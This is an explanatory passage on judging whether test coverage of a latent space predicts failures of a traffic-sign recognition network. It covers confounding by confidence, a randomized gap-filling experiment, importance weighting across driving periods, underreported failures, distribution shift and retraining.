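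Even if a network fails far more often on inputs in untested cells, coverage may not help predict failures once the network's confidence is known. Suppose 800 of 10,000 signs fall in untested cells, and the network has low confidence on 400 of these and on 230 of the other 9,200. It misreads 20% of the low-confidence signs in each group and no others. The failure rates are 10% in untested cells and 0.5% in tested ones, as before. But all 126 failures are among the 630 low-confidence signs, and among signs with the same confidence, the failure rate is the same in tested and untested cells.

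Coverage would be more valuable if it caught failures that the network makes confidently. The company can check this by comparing tested and untested cells among high-confidence signs only. Indirect coverage is more likely to help with signs that the tested network confuses completely, because two signs with identical latent vectors in that network also get identical confidence scores.

### Separating cause from coincidence

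If untested cells do fail more often, the cause may be missing training data rather than missing tests, since rare conditions tend to be absent from both. The company can partly allow for this by comparing tested and untested cells that contain similar numbers of training images.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. Suppose the team finds 40 untested cells that occur in normal use. It randomly chooses 20, collects tests for them and fixes any problems the tests reveal, and leaves the other 20 until the next release. If the chosen cells then have a lower failure rate in use than the other 20, filling gaps probably helped. The team shouldn't leave testing to chance in conditions where a failure could be dangerous, such as heavy rain at night, so the result would apply only to less critical conditions.

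Finding out whether better-covered systems are safer would require many of them, all measured with the same encoder and cells. With only ten systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The systems would also have to operate in similar conditions, or the analysis would have to correct for the differences.

Lu and colleagues offer one such correction. If a region $k$ of the latent space contains a share $p_k$ of the recordings from one period and $q_k$ of those from another, they give each recording from the earlier period a weight of

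$$w_k=\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

If cut-ins by large vehicles make up 2% of an earlier week's recordings and 4% of a later week's, each such recording from the earlier week counts twice. The method applied these weights only in regions where the two periods differed. In a test on three separate weeks of driving, it estimated the rate of uncomfortable driving in the two later weeks with relative errors of 0.96% and 0.50%.

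The weights can't correct for regions with no data, because $p_k$ is zero there. In the traffic-sign example, a company that weighted its tests to match the proportions of signs in the ten tested cells would still predict a failure rate of 0.5% instead of 1.26%.

### Unnoticed failures, changing conditions and retraining

Drivers' reports are a poor substitute for a labelled random sample because drivers don't notice many failures. Among 10,000 signs, the network in the main example fails on 80 in untested cells and 46 in tested ones. Suppose drivers report half of the failures in ordinary conditions, but only 10% of those in glare or heavy rain at night, when they may not be able to read the sign themselves. The company receives 8 reports from untested cells and 23 from tested ones. Untested cells then seem to account for 26% of failures, when the true share is 63%.

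People who label the images can also miss failures, particularly in glare. They could check a doubtful sign against a map or a clearer image taken a moment later. Leaving out every sign marked "can't tell" could remove many failures from the untested cells, so the company should report how many signs were marked this way in each group.

The failure rate can also change without any change to the network or its tests. If the cars move to a sunnier region and the share of signs in untested cells doubles from 8% to 16%, the overall failure rate rises from 1.26% to 2.02%. Plain coverage stays at 62.5% of the cells.

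In DiDi's data, recordings differed more between regions than between weeks. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two sets of recordings apart by their latent vectors. It was right 53.3% of the time for different weeks in the same region and 66.5% for different regions in the same week, compared with 50% for guessing. Results from one city may therefore not apply in another.

The choice of encoder affects which changes a company can detect. With 64-dimensional latent vectors, Lu and colleagues found regions where two periods differed. With 128 dimensions they found none, and with 10 they found regions that hardly overlapped with those found using 64. A company should therefore choose several encoders before release and report the results for all of them.

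A retrained classifier may fail on different signs, so the company shouldn't combine failures from two versions and compare them with the old version's tests. It can keep running the old classifier on newly recorded images, because the classifier's answers don't affect which signs the camera passes. It can't do this with a complete driving system, whose decisions change what happens next, so it has to analyse each version's journeys separately.

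Developers will also want to add the images that caused failures to the training data or the tests. The cells containing those images are then no longer untested for the next version. To check whether that version still fails in the remaining untested cells, the company needs a new random sample of images from operation.
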